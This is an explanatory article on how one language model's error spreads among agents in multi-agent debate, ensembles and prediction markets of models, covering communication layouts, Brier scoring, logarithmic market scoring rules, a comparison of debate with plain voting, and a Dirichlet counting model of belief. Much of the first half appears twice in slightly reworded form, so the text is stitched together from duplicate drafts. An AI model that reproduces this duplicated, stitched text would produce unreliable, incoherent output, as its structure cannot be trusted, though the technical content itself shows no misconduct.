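# How one model's error spreads in multi-agent debate and in prediction markets of models

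## How debate systems and prediction markets pass information between models

Multi-agent systems give one question to several running instances of a language model, called agents, and combine their outputs. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. In a prediction market of models, they trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the group's forecast. Developers build such groups because a single run of a model is unreliable. The model picks its words partly at random, so a second run may avoid an error made in the first. The extra agents help little if one agent persuades the rest to adopt its mistake, or if they all made the same mistake to begin with.

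### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work varies. In the first round, each agent gets only the question and writes a solution. The software that runs the debate then copies the other agents' solutions into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The agents exchange no other information. This step can repeat for several rounds, and if the agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides the answer. Some systems replace the vote with a judge, another model that reads the final answers and picks or writes the group's answer.

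One worked example of debate is a word problem about the number of gems in a treasure chest. In the first round, one agent answered 225 and another answered 595. One revised answer in the second round was 560, and by the third round both agents gave the correct answer, 595. Changing from a wrong answer to the right one after reading other agents' responses is a useful change, but the procedure does not favour useful changes over harmful ones. Each agent reads the other's answer and argument, then keeps or changes its own answer. If the agent that answered 595 had found the argument for 225 convincing, it would have made a harmful change, and the debate would have ended in agreement on 225.

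Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the loop as a formula:

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t))

Here y(i, t) is the answer of agent i in round t, x is the question, R(i, t) is the set of answers from the previous round that agent i can see, and D is one step of reading and revising. All agents revise at the same time, so no agent sees an answer from the current round. With zero rounds of D, the procedure is a plain vote, which takes the most common answer among agents that have never seen each other's work. The plain vote is therefore the natural baseline for debate, since it uses the same first answers and leaves out only the exchange between agents.

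The word "debate" has a different meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum contest in which two agents argue before a human judge, to help people oversee AI systems on questions too hard to check directly. Agents in multi-agent debate don't compete with each other, and there is no penalty for abandoning an answer.

### Who reads whom

In the original all-to-all layout every agent reads every other agent. This gets expensive, because each added agent lengthens everybody's prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, treated the layout as a graph, with agents as points and a link wherever two agents can read each other. They measured its density as

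D = 2E / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of agents and E the number of links (this D has nothing to do with the revision step above). Six agents who all read each other have 15 links and a density of 1. Six agents in a ring, each reading two neighbours, have 6 links and a density of 2/5.

On 100 algebra problems with GPT-3.5, the ring scored 66.0% and the all-to-all layout 64.0%, and the ring used 41.5% fewer input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for). The margins of error, 2.3 and 1.4 points, are about as large as the difference in scores, so there is stronger evidence for the token saving than for the accuracy gain. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model.

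The layout affects how errors spread, which an accuracy table does not show. When six agents all read each other's answers, the other five see a wrong first answer by the second round. In a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours, only two see it by then. An answer, right or wrong, needs three rounds of reading to reach the agent on the opposite side of the ring, and it gets there only if the agents in between adopt it, because each agent passes on only its own latest answer.

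In the central layout described by Choi and colleagues, one agent gathers the others' responses and writes the updated response in each round. Another agent's mistake therefore spreads only if the central agent accepts it, while the central agent's own mistakes reach everyone.

Newer designs choose the links between agents while the debate is running. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes links that depend on the agents' confidence, how far their answers diverge, the state of the task and past reliability. It is unclear how much these methods help. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares designed layouts with simple random ones under matched conditions, and argues that connecting each agent to a few distinct, randomly chosen peers improves cost-efficiency.

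### Ensembles

In the simplest alternative, the agents forecast without reading each other's answers, and the software takes the mean or median of their forecasts. Forecasters call this an ensemble. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts from 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the ensemble and a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fair-sized difference.

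*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble, built for investment analysts, that forecasts whether announced company mergers will go through. Twelve research agents collect material such as regulatory filings, shareholdings and precedents, and the software joins their findings into one briefing, typically of 6,800 to 10,000 tokens. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past deals then reads the briefing five times at low temperature, making a separate forecast each time, and the system reports the median.

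Using the median instead of the mean limits the effect of one badly wrong run. Suppose that four runs give 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75, and a fifth gives 0.10. The mean is 0.60, while the median is 0.72. With either method, the bad forecast can shift the combined forecast, but it can't influence the other four runs because they aren't shown it.

### Grading a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Language models are often underconfident or overconfident. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that their models hedge. A model may give 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence on a test of common misconceptions. Their agents,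 copies of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidences between 0.9 and 1.0, while a single copy was right about 70% of the time. Overconfident agents are more dangerous to a group than underconfident ones, at least where an agent's confidence determines how much the others heed it or how much it bets.

Alur and colleagues grade forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual belief. For example, an agent whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if it exaggerates to 0.9. In general, an agent with belief r that reports p has an expected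 score of r(1 − r) + (p − r)², which is lowest only when p equals r. The scoring rule alone does not make a model honest or well calibrated. If a model's belief is 0.95 when 0.7 would be right, the report with the best expected score, calculated from that belief, is still 0.95.

The square in the formula also explains why averaging helps. If one agent reports 1 and another 0, their scores average 0.5 whatever the outcome, while their mean forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Real gains are smaller because real forecasts disagree less. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, Alur and colleagues scored a single forecast at 0.1182, the mean of ten at 0.1140 and the median of ten at 0.1138. Stretching the mean away from 0.5 to correct for hedging, a method known as Platt scaling, lowered its score to 0.1076. Stretching makes the score worse when the mean is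 on the wrong side of 0.5, because it moves the forecast further from the outcome.

A supervisor agent received all ten forecasts with their reasoning and wrote a final one, which scored 0.1168, worse than the mean of the ten. The supervisor's reasoning showed that it did worse because it gave outliers too much weight. An outlier counts for only a tenth of the plain mean, but a supervisor that finds it persuasive can give it far more weight. A better version, which scored 0.1125, ran its own searches on the points where the forecasts disagreed and replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in its correction.

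### A market that runs on a scoring rule

Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money. A contract pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy. With only a few agents, there may be nobody to sell, so experiments often use an automatic market maker that always offers a price. The standard one is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) explains that a market scoring rule draws good estimates from individuals, as scoring rules do, and from groups, as betting markets do.

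The market maker keeps a count q_i of the shares it has sold on each outcome i. From these counts it computes a cost function,

C(q) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

with natural logarithms and a constant b that the operator chooses. A trader who changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

The prices always add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. The charge depends only on the starting and ending counts (*LOPMM*, 2026), so a trader saves nothing by splitting a purchase into small steps.

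In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no shares sold, both prices start at 0.5. An agent who believes that the event has a probability of 0.8 buys "yes" shares until their price reaches 0.8. By the price formula, this happens when exp(q/100) = 4, so the agent buys q = 100 × log 4 = 138.6 shares. They cost 100 × log(4 + 1) − 100 × log(1 + 1) = 91.6 in total, or about 0.66 each on average, since the price rises during the purchase. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6 and the agent gains 47.0; otherwise the agent loses the 91.6.

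Given its belief, the agent expects to gain 0.8 × 138.6 − 91.6 = 19.3. It would expect to gain 16.7 if it stopped at a price of 0.7, and 14.8 if it pushed the price to 0.9. Its expected gain is highest when the price matches its belief, just as its expected Brier score is best when it reports its true belief. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains why.

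## How debate systems and prediction markets pass information between models

Multi-agent systems put one question to several instances of a language model, called agents, and combine their outputs. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. In a prediction market of models, they trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the group's forecast. Developers build these systems because a single run of a model is unreliable. The model picks its words partly at random, so a second run may avoid an error made in the first. Extra agents help little if the others adopt one agent's mistake, or if they all start with the same mistake.

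### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work modifies. In the first round, each agent sees only the question and writes out a solution. The software that runs the debate then copies the other agents' solutions into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This copied text is the only information the agents receive from each other. The exchange can repeat for several rounds, and if the agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote usually decides the answer. Some systems replace the vote with a judge, another model that reads the final answers and picks or writes the group's answer.

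One worked example from 2023 is a word problem about the number of gems in a treasure chest. In the first round one agent answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. A revised answer of 560 appeared in the second round, and by the third both agents answered 595. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one after reading peers' answers is a useful change, and switching from a right answer to a wrong one is a harmful change. Nothing in the procedure favours useful changes, because each agent simply sees a rival answer with an argument attached and either switches or keeps its own. If the agent that answered 595 had found the argument for 225 convincing, both agents could have ended up agreeing on 225.

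Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the loop as a formula:

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t))

Here y(i, t) is the answer of agent i in round t, x is the question, R(i, t) is the set of answers from the previous round that agent i can see, and D is one step of reading and revising. All agents revise at the same time, so no agent sees an answer from the current round. With zero rounds of D, the procedure is a plain vote, which takes the most common answer among agents that have not seen each other's answers. The plain vote is therefore the natural baseline for debate, since it uses the same first answers and omits only the exchange of answers between agents.

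The word "debate" has another meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum contest in which two agents argue before a human judge, to help people oversee AI systems on questions too hard to check directly. Agents in multi-agent debate do not compete, and an agent loses nothing by giving up its answer.

### Who reads whom

In the original all-to-all layout every agent reads every other agent. This gets expensive, because each added agent lengthens everybody's prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, treated the layout as a graph, with agents as points and a link wherever two agents can read each other. They measured its density as

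density = 2E / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of agents and E the number of links. Six agents who all read each other have 15 links and a density of 1. Six agents in a ring, each reading two neighbours, have 6 links and a density of 2/5.

On 100 algebra problems with GPT-3.5, the ring scored 66.0% and the all-to-all layout 64.0%, and the ring used 41.5% fewer input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for). The margins of error, 2.3 and 1.4 points, are about as large as the difference in scores, so the token reduction is better supported than the accuracy gain. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model.

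The layout affects how errors spread, which an accuracy table does not show. If six agents all read one another, a wrong first answer reaches the other five by the second round. If they form a ring and read only their neighbours, it reaches two. Any answer on the ring, right or wrong, takes three rounds of reading to reach the agent on the opposite side, and gets there only if the agents in between adopt it, because each agent passes on only its own latest answer.

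In the central layout that Choi and colleagues describe, one agent gathers the others' responses and writes the updated response in each round. Another agent's mistake spreads only if the central agent repeats it in that update, but the central agent's own mistakes go out to everyone.

Some newer designs choose the links between agents during the debate. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes links that depend on the agents' confidence, how much their answers differ, the state of the task and past reliability. It is unclear how much such methods help. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares designed layouts with simple random ones under matched conditions, and argues that letting each agent read distinct, randomly chosen peers improves cost-efficiency.

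### Ensembles

The simplest alternative is what forecasters call an ensemble. Each agent forecasts without reading the others' answers, and the software takes the mean or median of their numbers. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, combined forecasts from 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference between the result and that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fair-sized difference.

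*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble for investment analysts that forecasts whether announced company mergers will go through. Twelve research agents collect material such as regulatory filings, shareholdings and precedents, and the software joins their findings into one briefing, typically of 6,800 to 10,000 tokens. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past deals then reads the briefing five times at low temperature, making a separate forecast each time, and the system reports the median.

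Using the median matters when one run goes badly wrong. Suppose that four runs give 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75, and a fifth gives 0.10. The mean falls to 0.60, while the median is 0.72. With either method, the bad forecast can shift the group's number, but it cannot influence the other four runs because they never receive it.

### Grading a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Language models are often underconfident or overconfident. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that their models hedge, and may give 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence on a test of common misconceptions. Their agents, copies of the small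 open model Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidences between 0.9 and 1.0, while a single copy was right about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is more dangerous than hedging in a group, at least where an agent's confidence determines how much the others heed it or how much it bets.

Alur and colleagues grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is (p − o)² for a forecast p, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual belief. An agent whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if it exaggerates to 0.9. In general, an agent with belief r that reports p has an expected score of r(1 − r) + (p − r)², and the second term is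 zero only when p equals r. The scoring rule does not make a model well calibrated, because a model that believes 0.95 when 0.7 would be right still gets its best expected score, calculated from that belief, by reporting 0.95.

The square in the formula is also why averaging helps. If one agent reports 1 and another 0, their two scores average 0.5 whatever happens, while their mean forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Real gains are smaller because real forecasts disagree less. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182, the mean of ten 0.1140 and the median of ten 0.1138. The Bridgewater team then corrected for hedging by stretching forecasts away from 0.5, a method called Platt scaling, which lowered the mean's score to 0.1076. Stretching worsens the score when the group's forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5, because it moves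 the forecast further from the outcome.

The researchers also had a supervisor agent read all ten forecasts and write a final one. It scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, and its reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. Each forecast has a tenth of the weight in the mean, but a supervisor can give an outlier far more if it finds it persuasive. A better version ran its own searches on the points where the forecasts disagreed and replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in the correction. It scored 0.1125.

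### A market that runs on a scoring rule

Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money. A contract pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy. A market with only a few agents may have no seller, but an automatic market maker solves this by always offering a price. The best-known one is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), from the economist Robin Hanson. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that market scoring rules draw good estimates both from individuals, as ordinary scoring rules do, and from groups, as betting markets do.

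The market maker keeps a count q_i of the shares it has sold on each outcome i. From these counts it computes a cost function,

C(q) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

with natural logarithms and a constant b that the operator chooses. A trader who changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

The prices always add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. The charge depends only on the counts before and after a purchase (*LOPMM*, 2026), so a trader saves nothing by splitting the purchase into small steps.

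In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no trades so far, both prices are 0.5. An agent who believes that the event has a probability of 0.8 buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.8. By the price formula, exp(q/100) is then 4, so the agent buys q = 100 × log 4 = 138.6 shares. The agent pays 100 × log(4 + 1) − 100 × log(1 + 1) = 91.6 in total, an average of about 0.66 a share, because the price rises during the purchase. The shares pay 138.6 if the event happens, for a profit of 47.0, and the agent loses the 91.6 if it does not.

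Given its belief, the agent expects to gain 0.8 × 138.6 − 91.6 = 19.3. Its expected gain would have been 16.7 if it had stopped at a price of 0.7, and 14.8 if it had continued to 0.9. The agent does best to stop at the price that matches its belief, just as it does best under the Brier score to report its true belief. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader's profit is the difference between two logarithmic scores, one for the price it leaves behind and one for the price it found. In the example, that profit is 100 × log(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 if the shares pay out. The market maker in effect pays each trader for improving the forecast and charges it for making the forecast worse.

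*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) describes b as a constant that controls how fast prices change as agents trade. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 9.2 with b = 10 and 916 with b = 1,000. A low b lets one confident agent with a small budget set the group's forecast, while a high b reduces the effect of every trade, including well-informed ones. A high b also raises the operator's risk, because a market maker that opens with equal prices on n outcomes can lose up to b log n, or 69.3 in the example.

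A debating agent sees a peer's answer and the reasons for it, so it can find a slip in the arithmetic, but a fluent bad argument can also persuade it. A trader in the market of Begin and colleagues sees only a price, such as 0.8, and not who moved it there or why. Several careful agents or a single rash one could have produced the same price. Later traders who disagree can push the price back at their own expense, and some designs weight each agent's forecast by the amount it risks. The members of an ensemble exchange no information.

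### Passed-on and shared error

When every agent in a group ends up with the same wrong answer, the error may be passed on or shared. In a passed-on error, one agent makes a mistake and the others adopt it. In a shared error, several agents make the same mistake independently, because they are copies of one model or have read the same material.

The supervisor that gave too much weight to outliers is an example of passed-on error, because it read a stray forecast and let it affect the final number. The merger system is an example of shared error. Jajal and colleagues examined its largest misses and attributed most of them to facts missing from the briefing, not to faulty reasoning. All five runs read the same briefing, so taking the median could not correct for a missing fact, and neither could adding more runs.

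The outcome of a debate may not show whether an error spread between agents or was shared from the start. Du and colleagues saw debates end in confident agreement on a wrong answer, which could happen either way. The agents' first answers help distinguish the two cases because they come before any contact. If all the agents started with the same wrong answer, they shared the error. If one started right and finished wrong, its peers' answers probably influenced it.

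A model can also change a right answer to a wrong one without any influence from peers. When Begin and colleagues had a single agent revise its own work for three rounds, its accuracy on the misconceptions test fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. A count of harmful changes in a debate will therefore overstate the influence of peers unless the experiment also includes agents that revise alone. Peer influence is even harder to isolate in markets, because every trader after the first has already seen a price that another trader moved.

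Cutting links between agents can stop an error from spreading from one to another, but it does nothing about an error the agents already share. In that case, the group needs different models or different sources.

### How many agents is a group worth?

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two agents' failures are related. It is the correlation between two lists, one for each agent, with a 1 for every question the agent gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated, 1 if they always fail on the same questions, and negative if one tends to fail where the other succeeds. ρ alone is not enough to determine why two agents fail together.

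Statisticians have a standard way to turn ρ into a head count. Suppose that N agents have errors with the same variance σ², and that each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the N errors then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of M fully independent errors would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.7 among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The formula then gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, so on this measure ten agents carry little more information than one. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the result approaches a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.43, as N grows.

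The formula for the effective number of agents describes the variance of an average. A market price is not a simple average of the traders' opinions, so Begin and colleagues call the measure a proxy that they did not derive from the way prices move. The effective number also doesn't measure how accurate a vote is. Eleven fully independent agents have an effective number of 11, but if each is right on only 40% of some set of yes-or-no questions, their majority is right on about 25% of them, and adding more agents of the same kind lowers that share. Ten copies of a model that always agree have an effective number of 1, but their vote is right 90% of the time if the model is.

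## Five copies of one model: debate compared with a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested whether a group does better when its agents read each other's answers or when they only vote. Each group was five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 so the copies would not all write the same thing. The groups debated for two, three or five rounds in the all-to-all, ring and central layouts. A majority vote over the final answers decided the result.

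The seven tests were 100 arithmetic questions of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f, 300 school word problems (GSM8K), two sets of exam questions (professional medicine and formal logic), two multiple-choice tests of common sense (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), and a task in which the agents pick the more helpful or harmless of two replies (HH-RLHF). The table shows the percentage of right answers on arithmetic and the average over all seven tests.

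| Method | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, average | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| Plain vote | 99.0 | 76.9 | 89.0 | 72.4 |
| All-to-all, 2 rounds | 76.0 | 73.8 | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| All-to-all, 3 rounds | 67.0 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| All-to-all, 5 rounds | 67.0 | 70.5 | 85.0 | 67.6 |
| Ring, 2 rounds | 84.0 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 69.9 |
| Ring, 3 rounds | 81.0 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 67.9 |
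| Ring, 5 rounds | 79.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 67.5 |
| Central, 2 rounds | 43.0 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Central, 3 rounds | 48.0 | 66.1 | 77.0 | 60.5 |
| Central, 5 rounds | 55.0 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 56.7 |

The plain vote has the highest average for both models, beating the best debate average by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama. Half of the eighteen debate averages are below the single agent's, including all six from the central layout, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single agent.

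With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, two rounds of all-to-all debate average 70.3%, while the vote averages 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still leads on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

Voting suits arithmetic because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. Suppose that each of five agents has an 81.4% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, and that no two give the same wrong answer. Two right answers are then enough to win, and the vote is right 99.5% of the time, close to the measured 99%.

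In debate, the agents read each other's mistakes before they vote. In the all-to-all layout, the average Qwen agent answered only 54% of the arithmetic questions correctly in the first round after reading, and about 49% in later rounds. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore happened at the first reading. Part of the drop may come from revising itself rather than from the peers' answers.

All-to-all debate lowered accuracy much less with stronger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and between 93.7% and 94.0% in all-to-all debate. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and all-to-all debate differed by at most 1.6 points on four of the tests. Other layouts still lowered Qwen2.5-32B's GSM8K score, to between 80.0% and 83.3% in the central layout and to 84.3% after two rounds in the ring, though longer ring debates scored above 93%. All of these models date from 2024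 or earlier.

### An answer the software could not read

Some of the earlier evidence for debate may come from the software that extracts each agent's final answer. Choi and colleagues told their agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, and on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 94.0% and two-round debate 88.7%. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' original debate study, the vote fell to 67.0% and debate to 75.3%, which put debate ahead. Those rules often failed to find a right answer in the text and marked it wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than debate's.

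Other groups have found similar results. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same two models and ran five-round debates among five copies of each. On GSM8K, debate scored 84.7% with Qwen and 85.0% with Llama, while the vote scored 90.8% and 87.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate beat the vote by 0.4 points with Qwen and 2.6 with Llama. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent methods, even when the debates used more computation.

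### Why reading peers can leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model, in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. For a question with K possible answers, the agent holds K positive numbers α(1), …, α(K), where α(1) belongs to the right answer. To respond, it first draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with these counts, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws its answer using those probabilities. Over both draws, its chance of giving the right answer is

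p = α(1) / S

where S is the sum of all the counts. The two draws represent the agent's uncertainty and the randomness with which a language model picks its words.

The agent then reads n answers from the previous round, its own included, and adds 1 to the matching count for each. If c of the n answers are right, its new belief in the right answer is

p′ = (α(1) + c) / (S + n)

Copies of one model start with the same counts. In the all-to-all layout they also read the same answers, so their beliefs stay identical. Each of the n answers is right with probability p, and the expected value of c is therefore np. Since α(1) equals pS,

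E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means its expected value after the next round always equals its current value. Reading peers' responses therefore neither raises nor lowers the agent's expected belief, however many rounds the debate lasts.

Take five agents with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each believes the right answer with 0.6. If three of the five answers they read are right, the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 0.6. If only two are right, the counts become 5 and 5 and the belief falls to 0.5. One agent's slip has moved every reader by 0.1. These are all the possible outcomes of the first reading:

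| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average new belief, weighted by probability, is 0.6, but in 32% of debates the belief drops to 0.5 or lower. If a group drops to 0.4, its expected belief stays at 0.4 in every later round, so it doesn't tend to recover. Because the counts keep growing, one answer shifts the belief by 1/10 in the first reading, 1/15 in the second and 1/20 in the third. The belief therefore settles at a level that depends heavily on a few early draws. This process is closely related to Pólya's urn in probability theory.

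The accuracy of the vote can change slightly even when the average belief stays the same. With a belief of 0.6, a vote among five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents read each other once and then vote on new answers, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over the six outcomes in the table. Above 0.5, a fall in belief lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equal rise raises it. The reverse holds for a group that starts at 0.4, whose accuracy improves from 31.7% to 33.3%.

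### How well the counting model fits

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies that all read each other meet this condition, but a ring can break it after one round. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents, each with counts of 1 and 1, of whom only the first answers correctly. The first agent and its two neighbours then have a belief of 0.4 in the right answer, while the agent on the opposite side has 0.2. The opposite agent's expected belief rises because it reads two neighbours at 0.4. Every agent on the ring has equally many readers, so the neighbours' expected beliefs fall by the same total amount and the average over the four agents doesn't change.

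A bigger problem is that the model counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. A correct derivation and a lucky guess each add 1 to the count. Real agents read each other's arguments, and a right answer might come with better ones. If right answers persuaded readers more often than wrong ones, expected belief in the right answer would rise from round to round. The theorem shows only what follows if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, so it can't show that debate is useless. Zhu and colleagues add that the model also leaves out the order in which an agent reads the answers and any improvement it makes by rethinking on its own.

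The direct evidence is mixed. To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues repeated the next round of a ring debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point. The agents' average accuracy changed little in six such comparisons, rising by 0.8 to 2.3 points in five and falling by 0.5 points in the other. Over whole debates, accuracy on most tests was nearly flat from the first reading on. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic in the all-to-all layout fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Accuracy on arithmetic was flat only after the large initial drop, which the counting model does not predict. In those two cases, reading seems to have lowered accuracy.

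The theorem also covers only questions with a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that a judge's quality score does not behave like a count, so debate could improve the writing without contradicting the theorem. Experiments have to show whether it does. Choi and colleagues tried debate on 30 news summaries and found little change in standard measures of overlap with reference summaries.

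### Tilting the updates towards the right answer

If reading each other's answers neither helps nor hurts the agents on average, debate needs some bias in favour of right answers to beat the vote. Choi and colleagues tried three changes to the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B. The "oracle" version freezes an agent's answer as soon as it is right, which requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used in practice. The other two versions use only the agents' own votes. The "Conformist" version lets an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the "Follower" version, an agent adopts that majority with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh.

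After five all-to-all rounds, ordinary debate averaged 70.8% in this experiment, Conformist 75.2%, Follower 75.8% and the oracle 82.9%. Conformist and Follower, the two practical versions, recover most of what debate lost, but both still score below the plain vote, which reached 76.9% without any debate. This is unsurprising, because both keep the agents closer to the majority.

The oracle's score probably overstates what a practical method could reach. An agent that guesses anew in each round keeps its first correct guess, so each round gives it another chance to be right by luck. Even so, the oracle scored only 94% on arithmetic, below the plain vote's 99%. One possible reason is that reading other agents' answers makes the wrong agents agree. Two right agents outvote three wrong ones that each give a different number, but lose if those three give the same number.

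Confidence could supply the missing bias without an answer key. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the same counting model, expected belief rises if readers weight answers by confidence and confident answers are more often right. In the example above, if the three right answers count 1.5 each and the two wrong ones count 1, the belief rises from 0.6 to 7.5/11.5, or 0.65. If the wrong agents are more confident, so that their answers count 1.5 each and the right ones count 1, it falls to 6/11, or 0.55. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models to state calibrated confidence.

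*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proposes giving the agents unequal roles. Supporters send criticism to a leader, which alone decides how to revise the answer. This breaks the symmetry that the martingale proof depends on, but that does not guarantee an improvement. The central layout also gives one agent control over the revision, and it had the worst results in Choi and colleagues' table.

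### Majorities that pull the minority over

In the counting model, ten peers with the same answer have exactly ten times the effect of one. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use a model in which agreement is far more powerful. A reader considers several interpretations of the question, and each response it reads multiplies the weight of an interpretation h by the probability of that response if h were correct:

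weight after reading = w(h) × P(z₁ | h) × … × P(zₙ | h)

Here w(h) is the weight before reading and z₁, …, zₙ are the responses. Suppose a wrong response is twice as likely under a wrong interpretation as under the right one. One such response doubles the odds in favour of the wrong interpretation, and six multiply them by 64. A reader that began with a 60% belief in the right interpretation ends at about 2% after reading all six. In the counting model, an agent with counts of 3 and 2 would go from 60% to 27% after six wrong answers.

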